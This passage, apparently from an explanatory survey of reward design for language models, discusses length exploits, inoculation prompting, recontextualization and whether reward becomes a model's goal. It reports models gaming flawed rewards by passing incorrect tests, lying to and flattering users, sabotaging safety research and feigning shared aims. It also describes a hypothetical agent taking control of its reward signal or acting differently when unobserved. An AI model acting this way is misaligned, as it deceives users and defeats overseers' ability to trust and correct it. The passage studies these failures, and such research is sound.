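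Adjusting the weights of different rewards does not always balance them. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), responses became too long both when the brevity reward had less weight than the accuracy reward and when it had more. The paper attributes the second result to the rewards' different scales, which allowed the accuracy reward to dominate despite its lower weight.

Responses can also get longer without any bonus for length. *Ring-Zero* found that the model's answers kept getting longer on problems it already solved at the first attempt. The researchers attribute this to the update rule, which gave long responses more influence by counting every token equally. Length stayed flat when they averaged over each response instead, so reading the reward function alone would not have revealed the cause.

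These failures help explain the appeal of plain outcome rewards. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that sparse rewards give models fewer opportunities to exploit them. Another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes some models that exploited learned rewards by adding unnecessary steps and others that did so by taking hardly any steps.

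### The same reward under different instructions

The behaviour that a reward reinforces in a language model depends on the instruction the model was given. Suppose a coding task comes with a few tests, and the model is rewarded for writing code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers. If the user asked for a program that works on all inputs, the reward reinforces ignoring the user, but if the user asked only for code that passes the tests, it reinforces doing as the user asked.

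*Inoculation prompting* uses this. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate flawed examples, including code of this kind. When the training instructions explicitly asked for the flaw, the models showed less of it later under ordinary instructions and still learned most of the useful skills in the examples.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating was rewarded. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other situations, for example by sabotaging safety research and pretending to share its trainers' aims. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat from the same rewards, but most of the wider misbehaviour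 disappeared.

*Recontextualization* changes the instruction after a model writes a response and before it is trained on that response. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) had models write responses under instructions that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained them as if the instructions had permitted it. The models learned to behave well even when they had permission not to, and were less likely to learn misbehaviour that the flawed reward favoured, such as writing code to pass incorrect tests, lying to users and flattering them.

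The opposite can also happen. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner asked a model to cheat on coding tasks, kept only the responses in which it didn't, and trained it on those with neutral instructions in place of the request to cheat. The model became more likely to cheat, even though it hadn't cheated in any of the training responses. They still contained some of the reasoning about cheating that the original request had prompted.

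Both methods require the developer to have some idea of what might go wrong. An instruction that permits cheating on tests does not help with a flaw nobody has thought of, such as the garbled text in *Ring-Zero*.

### Does reward become the model's goal?

Alex Turner, a co-author of both of Azarbal's papers, had given a general reason to expect such results in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In policy-gradient training, reward determines how strongly an update reinforces the computations that led to an action, and the trained system need not represent reward, let alone value it. Turner argues that people who assume a system trained by reinforcement learning will want reward are confusing a quantity in the training equations with the trained system's motives.

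Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever was guiding the robot at that moment, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later discovers that it can press the button itself, doing so would reinforce button-pressing, but the robot has no reason to want that, because training has strengthened its interest in rubbish. Turner concludes that a reward is better understood as a tool for shaping a system's thinking than as a statement of how good each outcome is.

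Wang's agents fit this account well. They gave up a reward of 10 for bonuses that could never total more than 0.1, which no system pursuing reward would do. The update rule had reinforced a habit that persisted even though it earned the agents much less reward. In a simpler case, the corridor robot kept pushing against the wall, having never tried the walk to the dock.

The opposing view is that these are failures of training, and that better training will produce systems that do pursue reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that plans ahead to maximise its reward and learns from experience what produces it. Its experience fits equally well with the reward depending on the state of the world or on the signal that reaches the agent's sensors. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent would probably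 test the second explanation, find that it holds, and take control of the signal. However, their argument assumes an agent that already plans to maximise reward, and Turner claims that training need not produce one.

There is a more direct reply to Turner, which is compatible with his description of the mechanism. If reward strengthens whatever led to it, it can also strengthen the habit of working out what the grader will accept. Unlike the robot, a language model has read about graders, tests and rewards before this training begins. Across many tasks with imperfect graders, a model with that habit will get more reward than one that tries to do what the user meant, so training will favour the habit. Turner's argument shows that a desire for reward isn't a certain result of training, but it is still a possible one, so developers have to look for it.

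If Turner is right, a reward function can encode an intention without instilling it in the model. How well the function specifies that intention doesn't depend on what a model learns. In recontextualization, the reward function stays the same, yet the models acquire different habits. A model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score may behave identically on every training task and earn the same reward. They would behave differently only on a task where the grader is wrong, or where the model predicts that nobody is grading.
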